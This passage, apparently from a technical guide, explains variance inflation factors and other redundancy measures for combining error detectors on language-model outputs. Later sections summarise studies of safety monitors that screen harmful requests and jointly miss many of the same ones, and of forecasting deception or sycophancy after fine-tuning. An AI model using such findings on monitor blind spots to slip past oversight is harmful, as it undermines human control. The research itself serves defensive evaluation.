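The variance inflation factor (VIF) is a standard check for overlap among the inputs of a regression. In a meta-model, it is the factor by which collinearity multiplies the variance of a detector's estimated weight. Collinearity means that a weighted sum of the other detectors' scores nearly reproduces this detector's score. To find the VIF of detector A, a team fits a linear regression that predicts A's scores from the scores of all the other detectors. If the regression explains a share R² of the variance in A's scores, then

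VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A detector's VIF is 1 if the other detectors explain none of its variance, 5 if they explain 80% and 10 if they explain 90%. The R² here measures how well the other detectors predict that detector, unlike the Cox-Snell R² in the Riley formula, which measures how well the meta-model predicts errors. The calculation needs no labels, so a team can run it on thousands of outputs before reviewing any of them.

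### Derivation from the variance of a weight

In a linear regression on the outputs of several detectors, detector A's weight depends only on the part of its output that the other detectors can't predict. A team could get the same weight by regressing A's output on the other detectors' outputs, then regressing the outcome on the residuals alone.

With a single input, the variance of the weight is σ² divided by the input's sum of squared deviations from its mean, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Let Σx² be this sum for A's original scores. The other detectors account for a share R² of it, which leaves (1 − R²)Σx² for the residuals. Hence

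variance of A's weight = σ² / ((1 − R²) · Σx²) = VIF · σ² / Σx²

O'Brien (2007) starts from the same formula in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*. Since Σx² grows in proportion to the number of outputs n, the variance is proportional to VIF/n. A detector with a VIF of 5 therefore needs about five times as much labelled data as an uncorrelated detector for an equally precise weight.

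### The running example

Suppose that the scores of A and B correlate at 0.9 across a large batch of answers, since both come from the answering model, and that C correlates at 0.3 with each. For A,

R² = (0.9² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.81

so A has a VIF of 5.3, and by symmetry so does B. For C,

R² = (0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.09

which gives a VIF of 1.1.

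When detectors are correlated, the rough standard error of a weight becomes √(VIF/m) instead of 1/√m. The next table applies this formula to the weights from the earlier worked case, which has 50 errors and 2,450 correct outputs, so m is 49.

| Detector | Weight | VIF | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: token probability | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.33 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| B: agreement | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.33 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
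| C: judge | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The team can't tell whether B's weight is positive. To reduce the standard errors for A and B to 0.14, the value for uncorrelated detectors, the team would need about 265 errors instead of 50. At a base rate of 2%, that means labelling about 13,200 randomly sampled outputs instead of 2,500.

The regression used to compute a VIF needs an intercept, which some software omits unless the user adds it. Without an intercept, two unrelated detectors whose scores both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 get a VIF of 3.9 instead of 1. Standardising the scores first avoids this mistake.

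### Overlap that pairwise correlations miss

The variance inflation factor (VIF) can reveal overlap among three or more detectors that no single pair shows. With only two detectors, VIF is 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation, so it provides no information beyond r.

Suppose a team has four uncorrelated detectors and buys a fifth from a vendor, which computes roughly the same four signals and adds them up. Its score correlates at 0.49 with each of the four, and none of the ten pairwise correlations looks alarming. But because the four are uncorrelated, regressing the fifth score on them gives an R² of 4 × 0.49², or 0.96, so the fifth detector has a VIF of 25. The other four have VIFs of 7.1, since each is nearly the vendor's score minus the other three. If the vendor's score were an exact weighted sum of the four, all five VIFs would be infinite, and logistic regression without a penalty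 would have no unique solution.

The same thing can happen when a team asks a judge to rate an answer's sources, logic and wording and then to give an overall rating. The overall rating may be little more than the sum of the other three.

### The limits of 5 and 10

By convention, many researchers treat a VIF above 5 as a warning and one above 10 as severe. Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, notes that proposed limits range from 2 to 10 and that none is generally accepted.

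O'Brien objects that VIF is only one of several factors that determine the precision of a weight. A larger sample, less noise in the outcome or a wider spread of scores can compensate for a high VIF. He compares three hypothetical linear regressions with three inputs each. The t-value is the estimated weight divided by its standard error.

| VIF | Outcome variance explained | Cases | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
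| 1.25 | 40% | 100 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 90% | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | 95% | 1,585 | 7.35 |

The second regression has 16 times as much variance inflation as the first. But its better fit divides the variance of the weight by six and its larger sample divides it by four, so the weight is slightly more precise. O'Brien concludes that a VIF of 10, 20 or even 40 is not in itself a reason to distrust a regression or drop an input, and warns that the usual remedies can do more harm than the collinearity.

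A detector can have a low VIF and still have an unreliable weight. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that there is no valid basis for using a VIF threshold to rule out false findings caused by collinearity. For a meta-model, the number of labelled errors often matters more than VIF. The weight of a detector with a VIF of 1 has a standard error of 0.23 when the training data contains 20 errors and 980 correct outputs, but a detector with a VIF of 20 has a standard error of 0.14 when there are 1,000 errors and 49,000 correct outputs. It makes more sense to compare √(VIF/m), where m is the number of labelled errors, with the size of the weight than to compare VIF with a fixed limit.

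### Condition numbers

The condition number measures overlap across the whole set of detectors. It is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised scores can have when the squared weights add up to one.

In the running example, the difference between A and B has the smallest variance, 0.1, because the two scores are usually close. A weighted sum of all three scores, with the most weight on A and B, has the largest variance, 2.07. The condition number is √(2.07/0.1), or 4.5. Unlike VIF, it doesn't show which detectors overlap.

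A common limit for the condition number is 30, which is much more lenient than the VIF limits. For two detectors with a positive correlation r, the condition number is √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), so the two measures correspond as follows.

| Correlation | VIF | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.894 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.949 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 0.998 | 225 | 30 |

A pair of detectors can fail the VIF check but easily pass the condition-number check. A condition number above 30 mainly indicates that rounding errors or tiny changes in the data could alter the weights.

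### What changes for logistic regression

The derivation above is for linear regression, where every output has the same noise variance σ². In logistic regression, an output with risk p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a risk of 0.5 but about 0.001 for a risk of 0.001. The exact counterpart of VIF therefore uses a regression of one detector on the others in which each output is weighted by p(1 − p). The unweighted VIF is a good approximation if the detectors are weak and all risks are similar.

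If errors are rare and most outputs have a low risk p of being errors, p(1 − p) is close to p. Weighting outputs by p gives roughly the same distribution of scores as looking only at the errors. The precision of the meta-model's weights then depends mostly on how the detectors correlate among errors, while the unweighted VIF almost entirely reflects how they correlate among correct outputs.

A logistic meta-model also lacks one of O'Brien's compensating factors for a high VIF, the better fit that reduces noise and makes the weights more precise in a linear regression. With strong detectors, the meta-model assigns many outputs risks close to 0 or 1, and these outputs contribute little information about the weights. A larger number of labelled errors still compensates for a high VIF, as it does in linear regression.

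### VIF in Alignment Forecasting

In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues report unusually complete diagnostics for a logistic combiner. Their system is built like a stacked meta-model, but it predicts the effects of fine-tuning (training an existing language model further on a new dataset) rather than detecting errors in single outputs. For each combination of a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, it estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the misbehaviour significantly more common. The labels come from multiple-choice tests given before and after fine-tuning.

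The combiner uses four signals:

- The base rate is how often this misbehaviour appeared across the training runs.
- Coherence is a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes towards this misbehaviour.
- Broad spillover is the dataset's highest coherence rating for any misbehaviour.
- Susceptibility is how often the model already chose the misbehaving answer before fine-tuning.

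The system reached an AUROC of 0.801, with a standard error of about 0.027, on 426 combinations of unseen datasets with five models more capable than those used for training.

Coherence and broad spillover correlate at 0.97 because one is the maximum of ratings that include the other. Both have a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 16, compared with 1.2 for the other two signals. The condition number is 7.9, far below the usual warning threshold of 30. The training set had 2,336 combinations. The misbehaviour increased in 574 of them, which gives 143 events per variable. Chen and colleagues kept both signals and used a light L2 penalty in the final system.

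Their unpenalised fit had 143 events per variable, but the weights for broad spillover and coherence, each with a VIF of 16, were still much less precise than those for the other two signals. Dividing each weight by its reported test statistic gives standard errors of 0.39 for broad spillover, 0.29 for coherence, 0.07 for the base rate and 0.06 for susceptibility. In a linear regression, two standardised signals with the same VIF would have the same standard error. The VIFs would also predict standard errors 3.7 times as large as for the other two signals, but the actual ratios range from about four to six. The ordinary VIF therefore understated how much the overlap inflated the standard errors in this logistic model.

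The combiner's weight was +2.81 for broad spillover and −0.79 for coherence. Taken literally, the negative weight would mean that data which consistently encourages a misbehaviour makes it less likely. Chen and colleagues attributed the negative sign to collinearity and tested this explanation by refitting the combiner without some of the signals.

| Combiner | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All four signals | 0.797 |
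| Without coherence | 0.802 |
| Without broad spillover | 0.809 |
| Without either | 0.736 |
| All four, no negative weights | 0.802 |

These versions were trained on slightly less data than the final system, so the score was 0.797 instead of 0.801. Removing either collinear signal made no meaningful difference, so keeping both did no harm here, but removing both lowered the score by 0.06. With the non-negativity constraint, coherence received a weight of exactly zero.

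The figure of 143 events per variable is also too optimistic because many combinations share a dataset. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for coherence rose from 0.006 to 0.031 and the one for susceptibility rose from 0.003 to 0.086. Neither VIF nor events per variable accounts for related examples. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each signal had a linear effect on the log-odds, and rejected this for every signal except the base rate. VIF describes only random error in the weights of a correctly specified model. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's warning to models with specification errors.

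### FakeSpotter and OBBStacking

*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) reports much higher VIFs for a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be viral misinformation. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, scores each text on 19 features, including emotional language, manipulative intent and several logical fallacies. Two logistic regressions, one for texts of up to 80 words and one for longer texts, turn these scores into a risk estimate.

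Manipulative intent had a VIF of 78 for short texts and 80 for long ones. Its highest pairwise correlation was 0.92, with emotional language in short texts. That correlation alone would produce a VIF of only 6.5, so most of the reported overlap involves several features at once. The model produces all 19 scores in one reply, and it may give high scores on every feature to a text that seems suspicious overall.

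The training set had about 377 short texts. Without a penalty on the weights, a VIF of 78 would make the weight for manipulative intent about as precise as one estimated from five texts with uncorrelated features. Spitale and Germani used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. They also kept only features that differed significantly between true and false texts, partly to limit collinearity. For short texts, all 19 features passed this test, so the filter did not reduce collinearity.

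On held-out texts, the AUROC was 0.86 for short texts (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and 0.83 for long ones (0.70 to 0.93). Severe collinearity evidently didn't prevent useful predictions, but the weights are harder to trust. Texts that cite references to dispute claims were more often false, yet this feature had the largest negative weight in the model for long texts. Spitale and Germani interpret the negative sign as a mark of careful journalism, but collinearity could also produce it. They found that the weights varied little across five cross-validation folds, which is weak reassurance because any two training sets share three quarters of their texts.

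In an older example, a meta-model divided weight among near-copies. In *OBBStacking*, Lin, Sun and Liu (2022) combined neural networks that locate objects such as ships and aircraft in satellite images. Their logistic meta-model estimates the probability that a proposed object is real. They first combined three different networks, then added three more versions of one of them, Swin, that differed only in training time.

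| Network | Weight among three | Weight among six |
|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| ReDet | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Swin, original version | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Swin, three added versions | – | 0.10, 0.08, 0.09 |

The four Swin versions have a combined weight of 0.36, not four times 0.24, so Lin and colleagues didn't need to remove any of them to prevent the copies from dominating. The weight was split evenly partly because there were enough labels, since the fit had no penalty that favoured an even split.

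### Shared signal and shared error

VIF uses only the scores, so it reflects the detectors' overall correlation, which mixes shared signal with shared mistakes. Suppose two detectors each have a separation of d and an error correlation of r. If the share of errors in the sample is t, then

overall correlation = (r + t(1 − t)d²) / (1 + t(1 − t)d²)

The term t(1 − t)d² is the variance that the difference between errors and correct outputs adds to each score. For example, two detectors might each have a separation of 3 (an AUROC of 0.98) and be independent given the truth. If half of the sample are errors, the term is 2.25 and the detectors' overall correlation is 0.69. If 2% are errors, the term is 0.18 and the correlation is 0.15. The same detectors therefore have a VIF of 1.9 in the first sample and 1.02 in the second.

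Shared signal alone rarely pushes VIF above 5. In a balanced sample, any number of detectors with a separation of 3 and independent mistakes would have VIFs of no more than 3.25. But shared signal can push VIF above 5 when detectors also share mistakes. Two detectors with the same separation and an error correlation of 0.8 have a VIF of 8.4 in the balanced sample and 3.2 in a sample with 2% errors. With a limit of 5, a team that oversamples errors would drop a detector that a team using a random sample of outputs would keep. To describe the detectors in use, the team should calculate VIF on a random sample.

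Random outputs have the opposite drawback. Nearly all of them are correct, so the VIF mostly reflects how the detectors correlate on correct outputs. Suppose two detectors have a separation of 1, the base rate is 2%, and their scores correlate at 0.3 among correct outputs but at 0.95 among errors. They miss almost the same errors, yet their VIF is 1.1. If the two correlations are swapped, the VIF is above 8, even though the detectors tend to miss different errors. Separating the correlation among errors from the correlation among correct outputs requires labels, which the measures in the next section use.

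VIF also doesn't show how useful a detector is. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the base rate and susceptibility both have a VIF of 1.2. Removing the base rate reduced the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.655, while removing susceptibility reduced it only to 0.782.

A high VIF can even indicate a valuable detector. In the earlier example of A and the name-rarity score N, subtracting N removes noise from A. If N has no signal of its own and correlates at 0.95 with the noise in A, both have a VIF of about 10. The best combination multiplies A's squared separation by this VIF, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99. A rule that drops inputs with high VIFs could lose this entire gain, though the gain lasts only while N stays correlated with the noise in A.

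VIF relies on linear regression, so it can miss a detector whose score is a nonlinear transformation of another's. For example, the probability of a nine-token answer is the ninth power of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the two scores contain the same information. If the geometric mean is spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, the scores have a correlation of 0.69 and a VIF of 1.9.

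### Unreliable weights, reliable predictions

Collinearity affects some combinations of weights much more than others. In the running example, the weights of A and B sum to 1.3 (standard error 0.15) and differ by 0.3 (standard error 0.64). The two scores usually move together, so the labelled outputs determine the sum of the weights well but contain little information about the difference.

Suppose two teams train on different samples. One gets weights of 1.4 for A and −0.1 for B, and the other gets 0.2 and 1.1. With an intercept of −3 and an average score from C, both meta-models assign a risk of 0.40 to an answer that scores two standard deviations above average on A and B. If the answer has the same score on A but an average score on B, the first meta-model assigns a risk of 0.45 and the second 0.07. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap between that answer's A and B scores is 4.5 times the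 gap's standard deviation, so such answers would almost never appear in a test set. They could become common if, for example, the company changed how it samples answers for B.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse this mechanism for any number of inputs. When a combination of inputs has little variance, it amplifies the random variation in the weights, so similar inputs can get large weights with opposite signs even when the predictions remain accurate on new data. An L2 penalty suppresses these combinations, but Sharma and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength can change the pattern of weights considerably with little effect on accuracy. A team therefore shouldn't use the weights of a meta-model with collinear inputs to decide which detectors to trust, even if it tuned the penalty well.

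Predictions were also robust to collinearity in logistic regression simulations by Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), reported in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*. The simulated models predicted complications after radiotherapy. The study used eight fitting methods to compare datasets with a median VIF of about 5 to 7 against otherwise similar ones with a median VIF of 43. Collinearity had no visible effect on AUROC or calibration with any method, but it made the selection of inputs less stable. The test data had the same correlations as the training data, so the result doesn't cover a system whose detectors become less correlated after training.

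### Dropping, merging or regularising

Dropping a detector fixes its weight at zero, and averaging two detectors forces their weights to be equal. Leeuwenberg and colleagues point out that both are strong assumptions and hard to confirm from the data when inputs overlap heavily. VIF can't be used to choose which detector to drop, since A and B have the same VIF regardless of which is more accurate. In the example with five detectors, the vendor's has the highest VIF, and dropping it would reduce the VIFs of the other four to 1. But the vendor's detector might still be the best single one, especially if the vendor chose its weights using far more labelled errors than the team has.

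Averaging works well for detectors of similar quality that measure the same thing, such as two token-probability scores. If the team in the running example averages A and B, the combined score has a VIF of 1.1 and its weight has a standard error of 0.15. But if the detectors differ in quality, with a separation of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and their error correlation is 0.9, the average reaches an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for A alone.

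An L2 penalty is a compromise between averaging the detectors and giving them free weights. In linear regression, a penalty of strength α multiplies the estimated weights in each direction by v/(v + α), where v is the variance of the scores in that direction. The penalty mainly shrinks the part of the weights that the labels can't determine. With α = 0.1, it halves the difference between the weights of A and B, where v is 0.1, but shrinks the weights by only 5% in the direction where v is 2.07.

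*Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* tests L1 and L2 penalties in a simulation with seven inputs, four of which have pairwise correlations of 0.8. At three events per variable, the median AUROC was 0.862 without a penalty, 0.868 with L1 and 0.872 with L2. L1 probably did worse than L2 because it chose among the four correlated inputs more or less at random. Leeuwenberg and colleagues also found that selection was least stable with methods such as L1, and they advise against letting the data select inputs when collinearity is high. These results are evidence against the advice in *Ensembles of Models* to prefer L1 for stacks, at least when errors are scarce. However, the differences in AUROC are small, and the four correlated inputs have VIFs of only 3.8, so the shortage of events explains much of the benefit of either penalty.

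For a team that only needs accurate risk scores, an L2 penalty is the safest default, and a high VIF alone is no reason to remove a detector. A detector may still be worth removing if it is expensive to run. Detector B needs several extra answers to every question, so dropping it saves most of the monitoring cost if the meta-model performs equally well without it on held-out labelled outputs.

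## Measuring shared errors and choosing detectors

With labels, a team can compare detectors separately among errors and among correct outputs, which VIF can't do.

### A table of misses

Chauhan reports counts for two detectors on 500 answers by Llama-3-8B to trivia questions. One detector measures agreement among repeated samples. The other, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The model got 205 answers wrong, and the detectors flagged them as follows.

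| Errors | P(True) flags | P(True) misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement flags | 119 | 23 | 142 |
| Agreement misses | 28 | 35 | 63 |
| Total | 147 | 58 | 205 |

His totals for all 500 answers imply the counts for the 295 correct ones.

| Correct answers | P(True) flags | P(True) doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement flags | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| Agreement doesn't flag | 35 | 202 | 237 |
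| Total | 64 | 231 | 295 |

Let a be the number of outputs that both detectors flag, d the number that neither flags, and b and c the numbers that only one of them flags. Then

correlation = (ad − bc) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

Among errors, the correlation is (119 × 35 − 23 × 28)/√(142 × 63 × 147 × 58), or 0.40. Among correct answers, it is 0.34. Across all 500 answers, it is 0.53, because both detectors flag errors more often than correct answers. The overall correlation therefore makes the two detectors look more redundant than they are.

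The joint miss rate is the share of errors that both detectors miss. The two detectors miss 63 and 58 of the 205 errors. If their misses were independent, they would share about 18 misses (63 × 58/205), or 9% of the errors. They actually share 35, or 17%. Under the "any" rule, the pair catches 83% of errors, whereas independent detectors with the same miss rates would catch 91%.

Chauhan's complementarity score is the share of errors that exactly one of the two detectors flags. The score here is (23 + 28)/205, or 0.25, compared with 0.42 if misses were independent. It is hard to interpret without the miss rates. Two detectors that each miss only 5% of errors can't score above 0.10, but a detector that flags half of the errors at random scores about 0.50 with any partner. On unanswerable questions put to GPT-4o, the judge and the token-probability detector scored 0.33, although neither had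 an AUROC above 0.53. The joint miss rate is more useful because it measures the share of errors that both detectors miss.

All these measures need a fair number of labelled errors. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.52 with 205 errors, but would run from about 0.17 to 0.64 with 50.

They also depend on the thresholds. Chauhan chose the thresholds that maximise the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and at these thresholds both detectors flag about a fifth of the correct answers. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they would miss many more errors, and the overlap might be different. A team should fill in the table at the thresholds it intends to use. Correlating the raw scores requires no threshold, but the result may be a poor guide to the extreme scores that trigger a strict monitor.

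### Errors that the judge also misses

In the running example, judge C is supposed to catch the confident, repeated errors that A and B miss. Chauhan reports how often GPT-4o, as judge, disagreed with each of the two detectors and on which kinds of error. These figures let us calculate how many errors of each kind the judge flagged.

| Which detectors flag the error | Errors | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|
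| Both | 119 | 100 |
| Agreement only | 23 | 16 |
| P(True) only | 28 | 17 |
| Neither | 35 | 4 |

The judge caught 137 of the 205 errors, or 67%. If its misses were independent of the other detectors' misses, it would have caught about 23 of the 35 errors that both of them missed (last row), but it caught only four. All three detectors therefore missed 31 errors, about five times the six expected if all three missed errors independently. According to Chauhan's taxonomy, only a judge can detect errors of this kind, but the judge rarely detected them on these questions.

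The judge may share the answering model's misconceptions, since both models learned from similar text. Mistakes in the labels are another possible cause. Chauhan counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently could count as an error. Good detectors would leave such an answer unflagged, and it would be counted in the last row. If 10 of the 35 answers were correct, the correlation between the agreement and P(True) detectors among errors would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. A team should read its joint misses by hand before concluding that its detectors share a weakness.

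### The loss from removing a detector

Correlations and joint misses describe pairs of detectors. To measure what one detector contributes to the whole stack, a team can remove it, refit the meta-model and compare the AUROC on held-out outputs with that of the full stack. The drop in AUROC reflects both the detector's accuracy and its overlap with the others.

In the earlier calculation for the running example, all three detectors together reached an AUROC of 0.85. The table shows what each removal costs.

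| Removed | AUROC of the rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| A and B | 0.76 | 0.09 |

Removing A or B alone barely reduces performance, but removing both reduces it more than removing C does, so a team should test removing groups of related detectors as well as single ones. It also has to refit the meta-model after each removal. If it only sets a detector's weight to zero, the remaining weights are no longer the best ones, and the test overstates the drop in performance.

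A loss of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error in most tests. The team can compare the two versions more precisely by scoring the same outputs with both and resampling those outputs to get an interval for the difference.

### Total correlation

A team without labels can measure the dependence among any number of detectors with total correlation. It is the sum of the entropies of the individual detectors' flags minus the entropy of all the flags together. Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Inside Out*, use it to compare checks on data analyses, each of which passes or fails, and convert it to an independence score:

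independence = (H(all flags)/ΣH(each flag) − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here H is the entropy and k is the number of checks. The score is 1 if the checks are independent and 0 if they are identical.

For the 500 trivia answers, the two detectors' flags have entropies of 0.97 and 0.98 bits and a joint entropy of 1.75 bits. Their total correlation is 0.21 bits, which gives an independence score of 0.79. Total correlation can detect nonlinear dependence, which VIF misses, but like VIF, it counts shared signal as redundancy. Even if the detectors' mistakes were independent given the truth, their total correlation would be about 0.04 bits.

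### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested four types of detector on wrong answers that a language model gives every time. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning.

Self-consistent errors may become more important as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. They made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, so these errors made up a growing share of the total.

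To compare the two kinds of error fairly, the researchers built test sets with equal numbers of each and the same number of correct answers. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The next table shows the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop | Range of drops |
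|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.15–0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.08–0.18 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly largely because the researchers selected errors for which the sampled answers did not differ in meaning. It falls slightly below chance because the samples for some correct answers do vary. The drops for the other detectors are more informative because the selection did not use token probabilities or internal states. All four types of detector weaken on the same errors, so their misses are correlated, and a stack built only from the answering model's signals is also weaker on those errors.

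As a remedy, Tan and colleagues tested adding a second language model that reads the question and the answer. A probe on this model's internal states scores the answer, and the combined score is (1 − λ) times the first probe's score plus λ times the second's. This amounts to a small stack with one free weight, λ, chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set used for testing, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set. Performance on varying errors also improved slightly.

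They chose this remedy because different models rarely repeat the same wrong answer. For the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made self-consistent errors, they counted how often another model made the same error just as consistently. The share ranged from 5% for Llama3.1-70B on trivia questions to 29% for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions. These shares understate how often the second model would fail as a detector, because a model that can't answer a question correctly can also fail to flag a wrong answer that it never gives itself.

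A further experiment kept Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model and changed the second model. The table gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Science | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.879 | 0.951 |

Switching from Qwen to a Llama model of similar size added about 0.01, while switching from a small model to a large one added 0.03 on science and 0.07 on trivia. The gain therefore came mostly from the second model's greater knowledge and less from its different origin. A large second model also takes a lot of compute, since it has to process every answer.

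### Pairs of safety monitors

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared all 21 pairs of seven monitors that screen requests for harm before a language model answers them. Four monitors are language models that read and classify the request. Two are probes on the internal states of the protected model, Gemma-4-31B. The seventh, Latent Guard, measures whether those states are closer to the average state for harmful requests or for harmless ones. The test used 344 harmful requests, each of which Gemma answered in at least one version. A miss is a request that Gemma answers and the monitors don't flag.

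Karne combined each pair with the "any" rule and tightened both thresholds until the pair flagged at most 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. Each pair's predicted miss rate is the product of the two monitors' miss rates at these thresholds, which assumes that their misses are independent. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Pair | Missed, "any" rule | Predicted if independent | Missed, average rank |
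|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Latent Guard | 190 | 192 | 211 |
| WildGuard, Qwen3Guard | 203 | 180 | 181 |
| Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 208 | 208 | 172 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 219 | 210 | 296 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 276 | 261 | 232 |

Fifteen of the 21 pairs jointly missed more requests than predicted, two matched the prediction and four missed slightly fewer. The average excess was nine requests. When both monitors miss most requests, even strong dependence can raise the joint count only a little, so a small excess can still reflect strong dependence. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had the largest excess, with 203 joint misses instead of the predicted 180, which implies a correlation of at least 0.3 between their misses.

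Shared misses only partly explain why combining monitors helped so little. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 requests at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best pair under the "any" rule missed 163, and would still have missed 149 if the two monitors' misses had been independent. Keeping the pair's false alarm rate at 1% required stricter thresholds, which offset most of the benefit of a second monitor. Without the stricter thresholds, the best pair missed 108 requests, but its false alarm rate was 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate.

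Averaging uses more of the information in the scores. Karne replaced each score with its rank among the scores of the harmless requests, averaged the two monitors' ranks and set a new threshold at 1%. This beat the "any" rule for 13 of the 21 pairs. Only WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard also beat the best single monitor, with 133 misses against 153. Some of this lead is probably luck, because this pair was the best of 21.

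Averaging did worse than the "any" rule for every pair that included Llama Guard 3, which alone missed 321 of the 344 requests. An equal average gives a weak monitor as much influence as a strong one. All seven monitors combined missed 184 requests at a false alarm rate of 1%, again more than the best single monitor. Karne calls these combinations stacking, but none of them learns weights from labels, so the results don't show how a trained meta-model would perform on the same requests.

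### Clusters of detectors for image captions

When several detectors correlate, it helps to find out what they have in common. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven detectors for models that describe images. Each detector scores how likely each object in a caption is to be absent from the image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, four detectors that read attention patterns or internal states correlated with one another at 0.69 or higher, and with the other three at 0.43 or lower. These are overall correlations, so they include shared signal as well as any shared errors.

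The four detectors also had correlations of at least 0.70 with the word's position in the caption. Captions tend to mention real objects first and invented ones later, so position alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.83, the same as the best of the seven detectors.

To test whether the detectors depend on an object's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before the object and scored it again. They also tried replacing those sentences with uninformative text, which removes their content but keeps the object late in the caption. Comparing the two results separates the effects of position and content. Position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in the scores of the two detectors that use attention, and for 20% and 67% in the other two detectors in the cluster.

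Chen and colleagues then trained logistic regressions on 5,000 images and added the detectors in groups, starting with position alone. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. A random score would get 0.23, the base rate.

| Inputs | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.51 |
| Plus two attention detectors | 0.53 |
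| Plus two detectors based on similarity of internal states | 0.61 |
| Plus one detector based on image representations | 0.66 |
| Plus two detectors based on token probabilities | 0.71 |

The attention detectors added almost nothing to position, although one of them had the highest AUROC of the seven. The two token-probability detectors had the lowest AUROCs, 0.72 and 0.74, yet they raised the final result by 0.05. The similarity-based detectors, the second row from the cluster, also clearly contributed. A detector could therefore correlate highly with the cluster and still be useful.

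The size of each gain depends on the order in which the groups were added. The gain from a group added late reflects only what the earlier groups lack, so the table doesn't rank the groups by importance. The gains also varied among the captioning models, though the full set always did best.

### Forecasting errors across companies

Models from different companies can make strongly correlated errors, so they may not serve as independent judges. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the mean only to 0.78.

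Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The standard formula for the effective number gives less:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

The value 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit for infinitely many models with this correlation. The paper's variance formula, 1/(k + k(k − 1)r), is also wrong. The corrected effective number slightly strengthens Spiro's point that asking three models is hardly better than asking one.

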